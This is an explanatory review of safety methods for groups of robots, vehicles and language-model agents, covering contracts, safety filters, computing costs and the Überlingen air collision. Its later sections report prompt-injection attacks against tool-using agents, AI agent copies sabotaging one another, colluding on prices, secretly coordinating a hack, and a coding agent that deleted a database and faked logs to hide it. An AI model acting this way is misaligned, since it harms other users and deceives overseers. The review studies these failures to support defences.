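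A contract specifies which of these compromises the trucks may use and what each may assume about the others. If every truck meets the contract, the group achieves the best score that circumstances allow. Dewes and Dimitrova also prove that a suitable contract exists for every group that achieves this score. But the contract in their proof prescribes each agent's exact program, so the proof doesn't show that a simpler contract exists or how to find one.

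The table shows how many seconds a laptop took to check the system by contract and to check the whole system at once. The last column gives the time to recheck after one agent changes.

| Example | Agents | Whole system | By contract | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots that help each other (small) | 3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Robots that help each other (large) | 5 | 9.1 | 15.7 | 3.1 |
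| Shared tasks (small) | 4 | 34 | 50 | 4 |
| Shared tasks (large) | 6 | 289 | 156 | 13 |
| Delivery vehicles | 3 | Over 1,800 | 329 | 24 |
| Synchronised response | 3 | Over 1,800 | 439 | 10 |

Checking by contract was slower in the three easiest cases and faster in the three hardest. The clearest gain came after a change, when rechecking was 5 to 44 times faster than a full check by contract. This speedup matters for fleets whose owners update one robot at a time.

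The gains from contracts are much smaller here than in the column of cars. One likely reason is that every agent in this model observes all the others, so checking one agent still involves the whole group's behaviour. The number of agents is a poor guide to difficulty, since checking the whole group at once did not finish within the half-hour limit for two examples with only three agents.

### Promises that hold with high probability

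Some agents cannot guarantee an outcome, because their motors slip or their sensors fail. In *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes*, Kalagarla, Low and colleagues have each of two agents guarantee that it will fulfil its task with at least a given probability. Each agent then plans for the worst behaviour of the other that is consistent with this guarantee, which is less pessimistic than ordinary worst-case analysis.

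If agent 1 fails with probability at most δ₁ and agent 2 with probability at most δ₂, the chance that at least one fails is at most δ₁ + δ₂. If each promises to succeed at least 90% of the time, both succeed together at least 80% of the time. The same sum applies to larger groups, so ten agents could reach a joint success rate of at least 90% by each promising 99%.

The researchers tested this with two robots on a grid. Each robot had to reach its goal and avoid an obstacle, and the two earned more reward when they were in different cells. On an 8-by-8 grid, planning for both robots together took about nine and a half hours, compared with 57 seconds for planning separately. The joint problem had 10.24 million variables, and each separate problem had 23,041. Across all tests, separate planning was 51 to 686 times faster and earned 97.9% to 99.8% of the best possible reward.

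These gains are large, but the problem was unusually easy to divide. Neither robot could affect the other's movement, and each safety requirement concerned only one robot. The robots had a reason to stay apart, but the method did not guarantee that they would, and in the aisle the danger is that both robots enter. Kalagarla and colleagues also did not compare their method with ordinary worst-case planning, so the tests do not show how much the promises helped.

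### What would settle the dispute

Evidence is missing for large groups in which agents depend on one another in both directions. In the column of cars, promises run one way, and the tests of circular contracts used at most three agents. A better test would use robots on a busy warehouse floor. Researchers should give the computer only the safety requirement for the whole group and measure the total design time, including the time to find the promises, for 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 robots.

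If this time grew roughly in proportion to the number of robots, the supporters of contracts would be right about computing time. They would also need to show that the robots still get their work done, which researchers could check for the smallest groups by comparing the reward with that of a central shield. If the search failed on crowded floors, or succeeded only after merging most of the robots into one problem, dividing the problem would have helped little where it was most needed.

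A theorem could settle the question for a whole class of groups, such as robots that sense and affect only those nearby. Someone might prove that an algorithm always finds suitable promises for these robots in reasonable time if such promises exist, or that no such algorithm can exist. The theorem by Bernstein and colleagues does not settle this case, because it covers all possible models and its proof relies on a puzzle that ordinary robots may never face.

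## What each approach costs while the agents run

Designers can spend hours computing a shield before deployment, but the robots and vehicles in the tests below have only 50 or 100 milliseconds to choose each action. The table shows what each approach has to do in that time, where n is the number of agents and m is the number of neighbours close enough to matter to one agent.

| Approach | Computation at each step | Growth | Messages |
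|---|---|---|---|
| Central filter | A safe joint action, from a stored shield or by optimisation | With n; up to n(n − 1)/2 pairs | n states to the centre, n actions back |
| Common rules | One check per neighbour | With m | None if agents can sense their neighbours |
| Contracts | A check that the agent's action keeps its promise | With the agent's own promises | None for fixed promises; otherwise neighbours' states |
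| Responsibility shares | A small optimisation problem for each agent | With m | One broadcast per agent; more if agents bid or negotiate |
| Worst-case analysis | A stored value or a neural network's output for each neighbour | With m if agents check pairs separately | None if agents can sense their neighbours |
| Enforceable agreements | A check of each action by the enforcer | With the number of actions and clauses | Each action to the enforcer, a decision back |

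Looking up an action in a stored central shield is fast, but for large groups the shield is too big to compute or store. For those groups, a central filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, with one constraint for each pair of agents that might collide. Fifty vehicles form 1,225 pairs, whereas a single vehicle may have only a dozen neighbours.

### Early work on a grid

In *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), Raju, Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to avoid both the stored shield and the central computer. Their robots followed planned paths on a grid and shared their next few moves with others nearby. If two paths led to a collision, the lower-priority robot searched for a detour around the paths of higher-priority robots. A robot that reached its goal dropped to the lowest priority, so every robot eventually had the highest priority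 and could go straight to its goal.

With 50 robots on a 50-by-50 grid, resolving a collision took 1.67 seconds in the best case and 83.5 seconds in the worst. In every test, the worst time was the best time multiplied by the number of robots, because the robots may have to replan one after another. That delay is workable for robots that can stand still, but not for cars in traffic. The proof of progress is also weak, because it allows a detour of up to 25,000 steps with 50 robots and a ten-move horizon.

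Raju and colleagues compared their method with a central shield computed at design time. Computing that shield was infeasible for more than four robots on a 5-by-5 grid. The comparison shows that their method could handle larger groups, but not that it was faster at run time, because using a finished shield takes only a lookup.

### The same filter, central and decentralised

Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (November 2026) made a more direct comparison in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*. They tested central and decentralised versions of the same filter, using the same learned driving policies and hardware.

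Each vehicle's fallback is to brake as hard as it can while steering along the middle of its route. A computer can use the vehicles' current states to predict their positions during this fallback until all of them have stopped. Let B be the smallest safety margin in this prediction, such as the smallest gap between two cars minus the 10 centimetres they must keep. The filter allows an action only if the same margin, predicted again at the next step, will be at least (1 − λ)B, where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, a margin of 4 metres can shrink to no less than 2 metres in one step.

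Full braking never reduces B for any pair, so it always meets every constraint at once. If the vehicles start in a state from which all can stop safely, none can face conflicting requirements like those of the robot between two others, which had to accelerate in opposite directions to meet its shares of the duty.

In the decentralised version, each vehicle broadcasts its state and route once per step. Both vehicles in a pair can then predict each other's fallback and calculate how much closer their next actions may bring them, without exchanging their intended actions. They divide this amount into shares that add up to one, with the larger share of the duty going to the vehicle approaching the other.

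Xu and colleagues chose ten policies that drove fast and often collided, all from an early stage of training. In simulation, 16 vehicles used a roundabout and 12 used an intersection, both modelled on real roads in Aachen. Each policy drove on each map three times for one simulated minute, which gave 60 runs per filter. In the table, an agent-step is one vehicle's action in one 100-millisecond step.

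| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Fallbacks per 1,000 agent-steps | Vehicles reaching their goal per second | Milliseconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 | – | 0.87 | – |
| Decentralised, looks one step ahead | 0.61 | 60 | – | 0.91 | 8.0 |
| Decentralised, brakes fully whenever an action fails the check | 0 | 0 | 65.7 | 1.18 | 12.3 |
| Decentralised, new filter | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 1.20 | 12.6 |
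| Central, new filter | 0 | 0 | 7.4 | 1.21 | 80.6 |

The central version took more than six times as long as the decentralised version, with almost no benefit. It also used the fallback more often, because it makes both vehicles brake when a pair fails the final check, while in the decentralised version each vehicle can switch only itself to the fallback. The filter that looks one step ahead was the fastest, but it often detected danger too late for the vehicles to brake.

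The decentralised times apply only if every vehicle has its own processor. Each is the time for some shared preparation plus the time the slowest vehicle needs. Decentralisation shortens the wait but doesn't necessarily reduce the total computing, because one computer doing all the vehicles' calculations in turn might take longer than the central filter.

In a separate test on the roundabout, Xu and colleagues varied the number of vehicles from 2 to 50 and timed 500 steps for each. The central filter's time grew faster than the number of vehicles, and with 20 or more it exceeded the available 100 milliseconds. The decentralised filter's average rose only from 3.3 to 8.0 milliseconds, and with 18 or more vehicles, 95% of its steps took no more than about 14 milliseconds. Dense traffic is slow, so each vehicle needs to account only for others close by, and even with 50 vehicles, none had more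 than 12 neighbours. Average speed with the decentralised filter was at most 5% lower than with the central one.

The researchers also replaced 1,264 human-driven vehicles in recordings of the real roundabout with simulated ones that used the decentralised filter. After further training, the policies caused no collisions, and the median journey took 10.3 seconds instead of 12.0. Part of this gain came from ignoring right of way, because the filter lets a car enter whenever entry is safe, even if a car already on the roundabout has to brake. The ride was also much jerkier than with human drivers.

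### What a late message costs

Xu and colleagues assume that messages arrive reliably and without delay. At the speed limit of 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres in one step, far more than the 10 centimetres of clearance in their tests. The two vehicles in a pair must also work from the same data. If one of them uses an old position, they may disagree about how much closer they are allowed to get, and the proof no longer applies.

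A central filter leaves less time for messages than a decentralised one. It spends 80.6 milliseconds computing at each step, which leaves about 19 milliseconds for all the states to reach the centre and all the actions to return. The decentralised filter leaves about 87 milliseconds for a single broadcast.

Designers can allow for a delay by requiring more space. In the motorway example for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the rear car has a response time of 0.3 seconds and needs a gap of about 70 metres. If slow computing or communication raises the response time to 0.4 seconds, the gap must grow by about 4.6 metres. A slow method can therefore be as safe as a fast one, but fewer vehicles fit on the road.

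### Training agents to do without the filter

Removing the filter after training also saves time. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, used a central filter only while their agents learned. The filter took 0.3 milliseconds per step for three agents. For twenty, it took 16.9 milliseconds, about a third of the 50 milliseconds available. The trained policy took 0.6 milliseconds per agent at every team size and needed no messages.

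Switching the filter off after training does not work. During training, the filter turns many unsafe proposals into the same safe action, so the agents earn good rewards for proposals that would have caused a crash. The filter also keeps them away from near-collisions, so they never learn to escape from one. With a standard learning method, agents trained this way collided in 98% of test episodes without the filter.

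Gadipudi and colleagues changed the training in two ways. The agents learn only from the safe actions they carried out, not from the actions they first proposed. The researchers also generate artificial near-collision states, calculate what the filter would do in each one, and train the policy to imitate the filter.

Agents that sensed only their surroundings then ran without the filter and had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes, with one or three agents at a time. The true collision rate could still be about one in 600. Policies trained with three agents also had no collisions in teams of up to eight, but with twenty agents at random starting points, 3.3% of episodes ended in a collision. The policies also controlled up to five real drones, and in 17 of 18 flights every drone reached its goal without contact.

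The remaining guarantee depends on how closely the trained policy imitates the filter. For agents that control their speed directly, the filter requires dh/dt ≥ −γh, as for the two robots on a line. Gadipudi and colleagues prove that if the policy violates this condition by at most ν, so that dh/dt ≥ −γh − ν, then h never falls below −ν/γ. If γ is 0.5 per second and ν is 0.05 m/s, the robots can come at most 10 centimetres closer than the filter allows, however long they run. At that point the condition requires them to move apart at 0.05 m/s, and the policy's error can at most cancel this motion. A safety margin of more than 10 centimetres would therefore prevent a collision.

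However, this does not establish a limit on ν for every state the trained network may encounter. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore also bound the probability of a collision, but this bound holds only if the training states adequately cover those the agents reach later. For agents that control acceleration, as most real vehicles do, the calculation error from discrete time steps can use up most of the margin, so the evidence that they are safe without the filter comes from tests.

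Xu and colleagues also trained the filter's behaviour into their policies, by penalising a policy whenever the filter had to change its action, but they kept the filter. In tests without the filter, this training reduced collisions from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre. With the filter on, the policies had no collisions, and the filter changed 6.1% of their actions instead of 13.7%. When a decentralised filter fits easily into each step, keeping it after this training seems better than removing it, because the guarantee remains and the policy rarely needs correction.

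### Checking an AI agent's tool calls

Software agents built on language models usually have more time for checks, because a single action can take seconds. But having another language model approve every action adds a noticeable delay. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, September 2026) introduced ContrAgent, which checks tool calls against contracts without using a language model at run time.

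Suppose an agent may issue a refund only after an approval, and only up to $42. Before deployment, a language model can translate this policy into a logical formula, which people then review. Software turns the formula into an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states. It starts in "not approved" and moves to "approved" when the approval arrives. Before each tool call, ContrAgent checks facts such as which tool the agent wants to use and whether the amount is at most $42, then works out the automaton's next state. A refund before approval, or a refund of $50 at any time, would lead to a state from which the agent can no longer satisfy the contract, so ContrAgent blocks the call and tells the agent why.

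The automaton's current state contains all the history a check needs, so checks don't slow down as a session gets longer. A rule such as "send a confirmation after every refund" is a progress property, which no single call can violate. ContrAgent reminds the agent of any such duty still open at the end of the session.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on 280 customer-service tasks with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without any safeguard, a task took about two seconds.

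| Safeguard | Success on permitted tasks | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| A second language model that judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The second model blocked almost everything forbidden, but also much that was allowed. In another test, a ContrAgent check took 0.16 milliseconds. A task would need over 800 such checks to add 0.135 seconds, so most of the extra time probably comes from agents retrying after a blocked call.

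That other test used recorded attacks in which someone had hidden instructions in an email or web page that the agent read. On GPT-4o, ContrAgent reduced the share of successful attacks from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the agent completed 71.8% of ordinary tasks, compared with 72.6% without protection. With a trained classifier, 8.0% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 41.9% of the tasks. The classifier takes about 50 milliseconds per call and a filter based on a language model takes about 500, but Xiao and colleagues did not measure these times themselves.

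Over 80% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no harmful tool call. Some, for example, only made the agent give a misleading answer. A variant that let through 0.8% of attacks used contracts derived from those same attacks, so this result is weak evidence of how it would handle new ones. ContrAgent was built on software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three researchers work. The tests covered single agents, not teams.

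### Coordination in teams of language models

Agents in a team also have to find out what the others are doing. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured the extra work this takes across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They gave single agents and teams the same computing budget and counted the turns each took, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response.

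| Structure | Turns per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 46.6% |
| Agents that work separately | 11.4 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised, every agent talks to every other | 26.1 | 47.7% |
| Central coordinator | 27.7 | 46.3% |
| Coordinator plus direct messages | 44.3 | 45.2% |

Centralised and decentralised teams needed almost the same number of turns, nearly four times as many as a single agent. Their success per token was about a third of the single agent's. On average, the teams solved barely more tasks than the single agent. They did much better on financial analysis, where agents could work on separate questions, but much worse on planning tasks whose steps depended on one another.

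*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict this, because it reports a clear advantage for teams it calls centralised. Teams of up to five agents each worked on twenty programming subtasks. When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, the median team finished 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. When agents chose subtasks themselves, the median team was only 0.88 times as fast as a single agent. These agents also sent more messages, overwrote each other's files and had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 when subtasks were assigned in advance.

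The two studies' results are compatible because "centralised" means something different in each. Kim, Gu and colleagues used a coordinator that exchanged messages with the agents throughout the task, like a central filter. Mieczkowski and colleagues divided the work before it began, which is closer to a contract or a common rule. This suggests that agreeing in advance saves messages, while using a central coordinator does not necessarily save any.

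A fixed division of subtasks can cause delays because no other agent takes over from a slow one. In each round, the slowest agent took a median of 2.64 seconds longer than the average when subtasks were fixed, and 1.42 seconds longer when agents could choose. A fixed division also doesn't help much when each step depends on the last. On such tasks, teams with preassigned subtasks used on average 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent and were only 1.13 times as fast.

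Better design can remove some of the overhead. If every agent in a group of 128 talks to every other, there are 8,128 pairs to connect. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, published in October 2026, replaces these conversations with a shared database where agents post messages and search for the ones they need. It reports better results on four kinds of task than with a coordinator or direct messages, with less computation, and further gains with up to 128 agents. The experiments measured useful work and did not test safety.

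### Which costs come with the approach

The absolute times depend heavily on the implementation. With 20 agents, the central filter that Gadipudi and colleagues used took 16.9 milliseconds, and the one by Xu and colleagues took over 100 milliseconds. Both use barrier functions, but the faster one treats agents as discs and looks only one step ahead, while the slower one uses the vehicles' exact shapes and predicts their motion until they stop. Solving the optimisation problem in the decentralised version took at most 0.2 milliseconds. Almost all the remaining time went into setting up the problem and checking the answer, so better code could probably make it faster.

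The growth in computing time also depends partly on the implementation. A central filter can leave out pairs of vehicles that are too far apart to collide. If each of 50 vehicles has at most 12 neighbours, no more than 300 of the 1,225 pairs remain. But the filter still has to choose all the actions together, and no vehicle can act until the centre has received the states and returned a decision. Better software can't remove that wait from central control, just as it can't remove the extra space that worst-case analysis requires.

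Designers can avoid the wait by giving the central computer a less urgent task, such as setting the responsibility shares in the scheme by Sah and Keshavan. If new shares arrive late, the agents can safely keep using the old ones, though these may be less efficient. But both agents in a pair must switch at the same step. If robot 1 raises its share of the permitted approach speed from 50% to 75% while robot 2 still uses 50%, they could approach each other at 125% of the permitted speed.

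## What happens when an agent does not do its part

If two robots' shares of responsibility change at the wrong time, the robots can collide even though both are following their instructions. An attacker who took over one of them could cause the same collision on purpose. In both cases, a robot relied on a false assumption about the other. All the approaches depend on assumptions about other agents. Even worst-case analysis needs the correct limit on how hard they can accelerate. The approaches differ in how much of the safety guarantee remains when an assumption fails.

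### Why assumptions fail

An agent may be unable to do its part because of a fault, such as worn brakes or a dead radio. It may misunderstand its part, for instance because two manufacturers read the same rule differently. It may also break its promise deliberately, because its owner gains or an attacker controls it. Sometimes every agent does what it promised, but the designers were wrong about the world, such as how hard the car in front can brake.

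Each of these causes needs its own defence. Engineers can estimate from maintenance records how often brakes fail, and fit a second set as a backup. A backup does not help against a misread rule or a wrong number, because every agent built to the same specification has the same error. The past frequency of deliberate breaches is a poor guide to how often they will happen in future.

### What is left of each guarantee

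The table shows what remains in each approach after one agent's breach, and what happens if the part that all agents share goes wrong.

| Approach | If one agent breaches | If the shared part fails |
|---|---|---|
| Central filter | It can steer the others clear if it detects the breach in time and they have room | All agents lose their protection at once |
| Common rules | Agents that the offender cannot reach stay safe | A wrong rule endangers every agent that follows it |
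| Contracts | Guarantees stand if they do not rely on the broken one, directly or through other agents | No shared part at run time, but an error in the original check can affect everyone |
| Responsibility shares | Pairs without the offender stay safe while they can still meet their shares | If a central computer sets the shares, wrong values can endanger any pair |
| Worst-case analysis | All guarantees stand if the offender stays within its assumed physical limits | No shared part at run time |
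| Enforceable agreements | A technical block still stops the action; a fine comes only after the harm | Neither blocks nor fines work |

A breach can also spread. A robot that swerves to avoid an offender needs room from its other neighbours, which may have relied on it to stay where it was. With contracts, the damage depends on who relies on whom. In the column of cars that Brorholt and colleagues studied, each car relies on the one behind not to hit it. If the last car fails, it may hit the car ahead, which can then no longer keep a safe distance from the car in front of it, and so on up the column. A fault in the first car does much less harm, because every shield allows for anything the car ahead might do.

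If a central filter stops sending orders, the agents may still be able to brake to a stop, as the two shuttles could. A hijacked filter is more dangerous because it keeps sending orders that look normal. Each agent can protect itself by refusing any order it cannot confirm to be safe. But in the aisle example, a robot that checks its orders without relying on the other robot must refuse to enter, so the pair loses the benefit of the filter.

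A central authority can also be late. If the agents have a second source of instructions, the delay can be as deadly as an attack.

### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The official account is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German federal bureau that investigates aircraft accidents.

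Two systems should have kept the aircraft apart. A controller in Zurich directed both aircraft, much like a central filter. Each aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance computer that works independently of the ground. At that altitude, when two aircraft are about 35 seconds from a possible collision, their computers coordinate to advise one crew to climb and the other to descend. The pilots fly these manoeuvres by hand, so the scheme depends on both crews following the advice.

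The aircraft were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet. The Zurich controller was alone, because management had for years let one of the two night controllers rest when traffic was light. Maintenance work had disabled the direct telephone lines and a visual warning on the radar screens. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict and tried eleven times to call Zurich. The Zurich controller was busy with a delayed flight at a second workstation, and gave the first instruction only 43 seconds before the collision.

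| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev starts down; TCAS advises its crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend |
| 21:34:58 | The Boeing's crew begins to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller, unaware of the advisories, repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS advises the Boeing's crew to descend faster |
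| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear the message |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the advisory was to climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller "is guiding us down".

Either system alone could have prevented the collision. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the first TCAS advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them. The BFU also concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted, because the Boeing would have stayed level. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both descended. Similarly,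 either robot can safely enter the aisle if the other waits.

According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, both crews followed the procedures they had learned. The Tupolev's manual ranked the controller's instructions above TCAS, while the Boeing's operator had based its training on a text that clearly put TCAS first. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets the worldwide rules, had not settled which took priority. Under its 1997 training objectives, pilots were to follow TCAS in such a conflict, as ICAO (2002) reminded governments after the accident. But its operating procedures let pilots use their "best judgement".

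ICAO changed those procedures in 2003. According to ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003), the revision began with the investigation of a near miss over Japan in January 2001, in which a crew also manoeuvred against its advisory. The report on that case came out eleven days after the Überlingen collision. Under the new wording (ICAO, 2003), pilots must follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory.

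The reverse rule, that the controller always comes first, would not have prevented this collision, because the controller had given the Boeing no new instruction and its crew would still have followed TCAS and descended. TCAS advised both crews and recalculated the danger every second, while the controller's radar picture changed only every 12 seconds. Where a central authority and a cooperative scheme overlap, designers therefore need to fix in advance which one takes priority, and that one should direct every agent in the conflict.

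### Noticing a breach while there is still a way out

The new rule still relied on both crews to obey it. TCAS could already reverse its advice when an encounter went wrong, but only under strict conditions, including that the aircraft had swapped their order in altitude and were more than 100 feet apart. The two jets descended almost together, so TCAS never reversed. The BFU cites a simulation of a modification that engineers had developed before the accident. With it, TCAS would have advised the Boeing's crew to climb while the Tupolev kept descending, an escape that would not have required any change from the Tupolev's crew.

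EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) reports eight more cases of this weakness in European airspace in the five years after the collision. Engineers proposed a revised logic in 2004, according to Lincoln Laboratory (2018), a US research centre that helped test it. The standard for the improved version, TCAS 7.1, followed in 2008. This version monitors whether aircraft comply with their advisories and can reverse the advice even when they are within 100 feet of each other (Flight Safety Foundation, 2009). The old conditions limited reversals because frequent ones would have made pilots distrust the system. Any monitor of this kind has to balance late alarms against false ones.

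TCAS 7.1 is an example of a more general design, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes for single machines. As in the scheme for RSS, a simple backup controller takes over when a monitor detects danger. In May 2016, such a system saved an F-16 whose student pilot had passed out in a tight turn. The jet was diving when the system rolled its wings level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

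In a group, the monitor must also check whether the assumptions about other agents hold. After a breach, the agent treats the offender as an opponent and switches to a fallback that works without the offender's help, but it can still rely on the other agents.

This works only if the agent notices the breach while the fallback is still available. For two agents that approach each other, the condition is

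gap when the breach begins ≥ gap lost before the agent responds + gap the fallback needs

The two satellites in the earlier example approach each other at 2 m/s. The controlled satellite can accelerate at 0.1 m/s² and the other at 0.05 m/s². In this case, both operators have promised to thrust away from each other. The table shows how much distance the controlled satellite needs if it responds at once, and if it coasts for five seconds before it detects the breach.

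| What the other satellite does | Immediate response | Response after 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Thrusts away, as promised | 13 m | – |
| Coasts, because its engine has failed | 20 m | 30 m |
| Thrusts towards the controlled satellite | 40 m | 61 m |

With the slow monitor, an operator who plans only for engine failure needs 30 metres, still less than an attack requires with an instant response. But if the other satellite might attack at any moment, the controlled one must always keep at least 40 metres, and the monitor does not reduce that distance. A mixed design can therefore allow more than worst-case analysis only if its designers can rule out some breaches. They might argue, for example, that a failed engine stops instead of running at full power, or that at most one neighbour fails at a time.

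With conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, engineers prepare several levels of fallback for each machine. They list the guarantees the machine can give and the conditions that other machines and its own sensors must meet for each guarantee. During operation, each machine checks these conditions and uses the strongest guarantee that still applies. A warehouse robot might drive at 2 m/s past a robot that guarantees to stay in its lane, slow to 0.5 m/s if that guarantee lapses, and stop if its own distance sensor fails. Engineers have already analysed every level, so the robot only has to evaluate a short logical formula. It still needs enough room to slow down when a condition fails.

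An agent can miss some breaches because it can treat silence as a breach only if it knows that another agent should be there. In 2006, two jets with TCAS collided over Brazil, killing all 154 people on one of them. The other jet's transponder, the radio that makes an aircraft visible to TCAS, had stopped working without the crew knowing. This also put that jet's own TCAS on standby.

### Experiments with groups of language-model agents

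A misunderstanding among AI agents can quickly become sabotage. In experiments that Anthropic published in August 2026, three copies of the same Claude model each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. With every model tested, the copies soon treated each other as deliberate saboteurs and responded with sabotage of their own, for instance by disabling the other copies' accounts, shutting down their programs or disguising their own programs.

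Each model had 120 four-hour runs. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. Even the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace. These runs show a danger in switching to worst-case assumptions after an apparent breach. An agent that disables its neighbour may turn a mistake into a conflict, whereas a robot that brakes because it distrusts its neighbour usually does little harm. The better fallback here was to stop and ask a human, which some agents eventually did.

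Agents also struggled with ordinary coordination. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build an online game. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but they merged few of them because the changes often conflicted. Some newer models avoided conflicts by rarely editing each other's files. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, so formal authority was not enough to coordinate the group.

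Agents can also cooperate at the expense of others. In a pricing game, three to eight sellers with identical costs each tried to maximise their own profit. When they could communicate privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a private channel, they still matched each other's public prices to the penny. No seller broke a promise to another, so a monitor that only checked those promises would have raised no alarm.

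Another experiment tested whether an agent notices an unreliable partner. The agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so lies eventually contradicted honest reports, but nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy at choosing routes fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. The scouts were simple scripts, so the experiment doesn't show how a whole team copes with a faulty member.

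Making agents more suspicious is not a complete solution, because a group that distrusts lone voices will handle a liar better but will also be more likely to dismiss a well-informed dissenter. In a further test, groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while individual members held the decisive evidence. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 runs, and groups of the other models in only 17–36%. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

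Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. In one run, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a new branch of code the same name. Shared mistakes weaken a standard defence against faults, which is to let several agents vote. If three agents are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases when their errors are independent, but in 10% when they always err together.

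All these experiments used one company's models in artificial settings, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. Similar failures have occurred outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes three, including one in which a group of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company. It also warns that harmful behaviour may appear in many copies at once.

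### Run-time checks or reliable agents?

To make AI agents do their part, developers can either train them to be reliable or build software around them that checks what they do. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* that safety should rest on the surrounding software. Their "runtime contract" is a set of checks that the agent cannot skip, rather than an assumption paired with a guarantee.

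Some of these checks block dangerous actions. Others require evidence independent of the agent's report before a task counts as finished. For example, if an agent reports that it has repaired a program, the software reruns the tests. The software also keeps a log in which each entry carries a code computed from that entry and the previous code, so altering an entry invalidates all the codes that follow.

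Ng and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on training. Training shapes an agent's tendencies with a limited set of examples, which don't cover all the situations and attacks the agent meets once deployed. An agent may also misreport what it did. In one case they cite, a coding agent deleted a database while changes were forbidden, then created 4,000 fake users and false logs to hide the deletion. A permission check could have blocked the deletion whatever the agent's reasons were. And if training is the only defence, no other safeguard is in place when it fails.

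Their data mostly show that such checks are neglected. Only two of the 12 agent systems they examined documented anything like a requirement for evidence, and they estimate that there are 8 to 12 times as many papers on training as on deployment safeguards. They also reviewed 52 incidents and judged which safeguard could have prevented or softened each one. Such hindsight judgements are weaker evidence than a test in which the same agents run with and without the safeguard.

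Those who put training first can reply that software enforces only the rules someone thought to write. For example, sellers who match public prices do nothing the software forbids. In the conflict over programming languages, some models made peace far more often than others under the same conditions, so the agents' dispositions mattered. Ng and colleagues could answer that most of the sabotage was possible only because the agents had administrator rights, and that an agent that cannot disable other accounts does not need to be trained to leave them alone.

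Both positions have the same gap when applied to groups. Ng and colleagues state a result about combining monitors, but it assumes that each watches a separate kind of event. A rule that two robots must not both enter an aisle involves events from both robots, so it needs one monitor that observes the pair, which amounts to a central filter. Training each agent separately does not ensure that the group is safe either. Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that safe agents can still form an unsafe group.

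Designers can divide duties between checks and training. Checks suit requirements that they can state precisely and test before harm occurs, such as a spending limit or a ban on deleting data. Training has to address situations that no rule covers, including how to judge that a colleague who seems hostile may only have different orders. Aviation needed both after the Überlingen collision. ICAO rewrote its procedures and training guidance so that pilots would follow TCAS instructions, and engineers changed TCAS to allow for pilots who did not.
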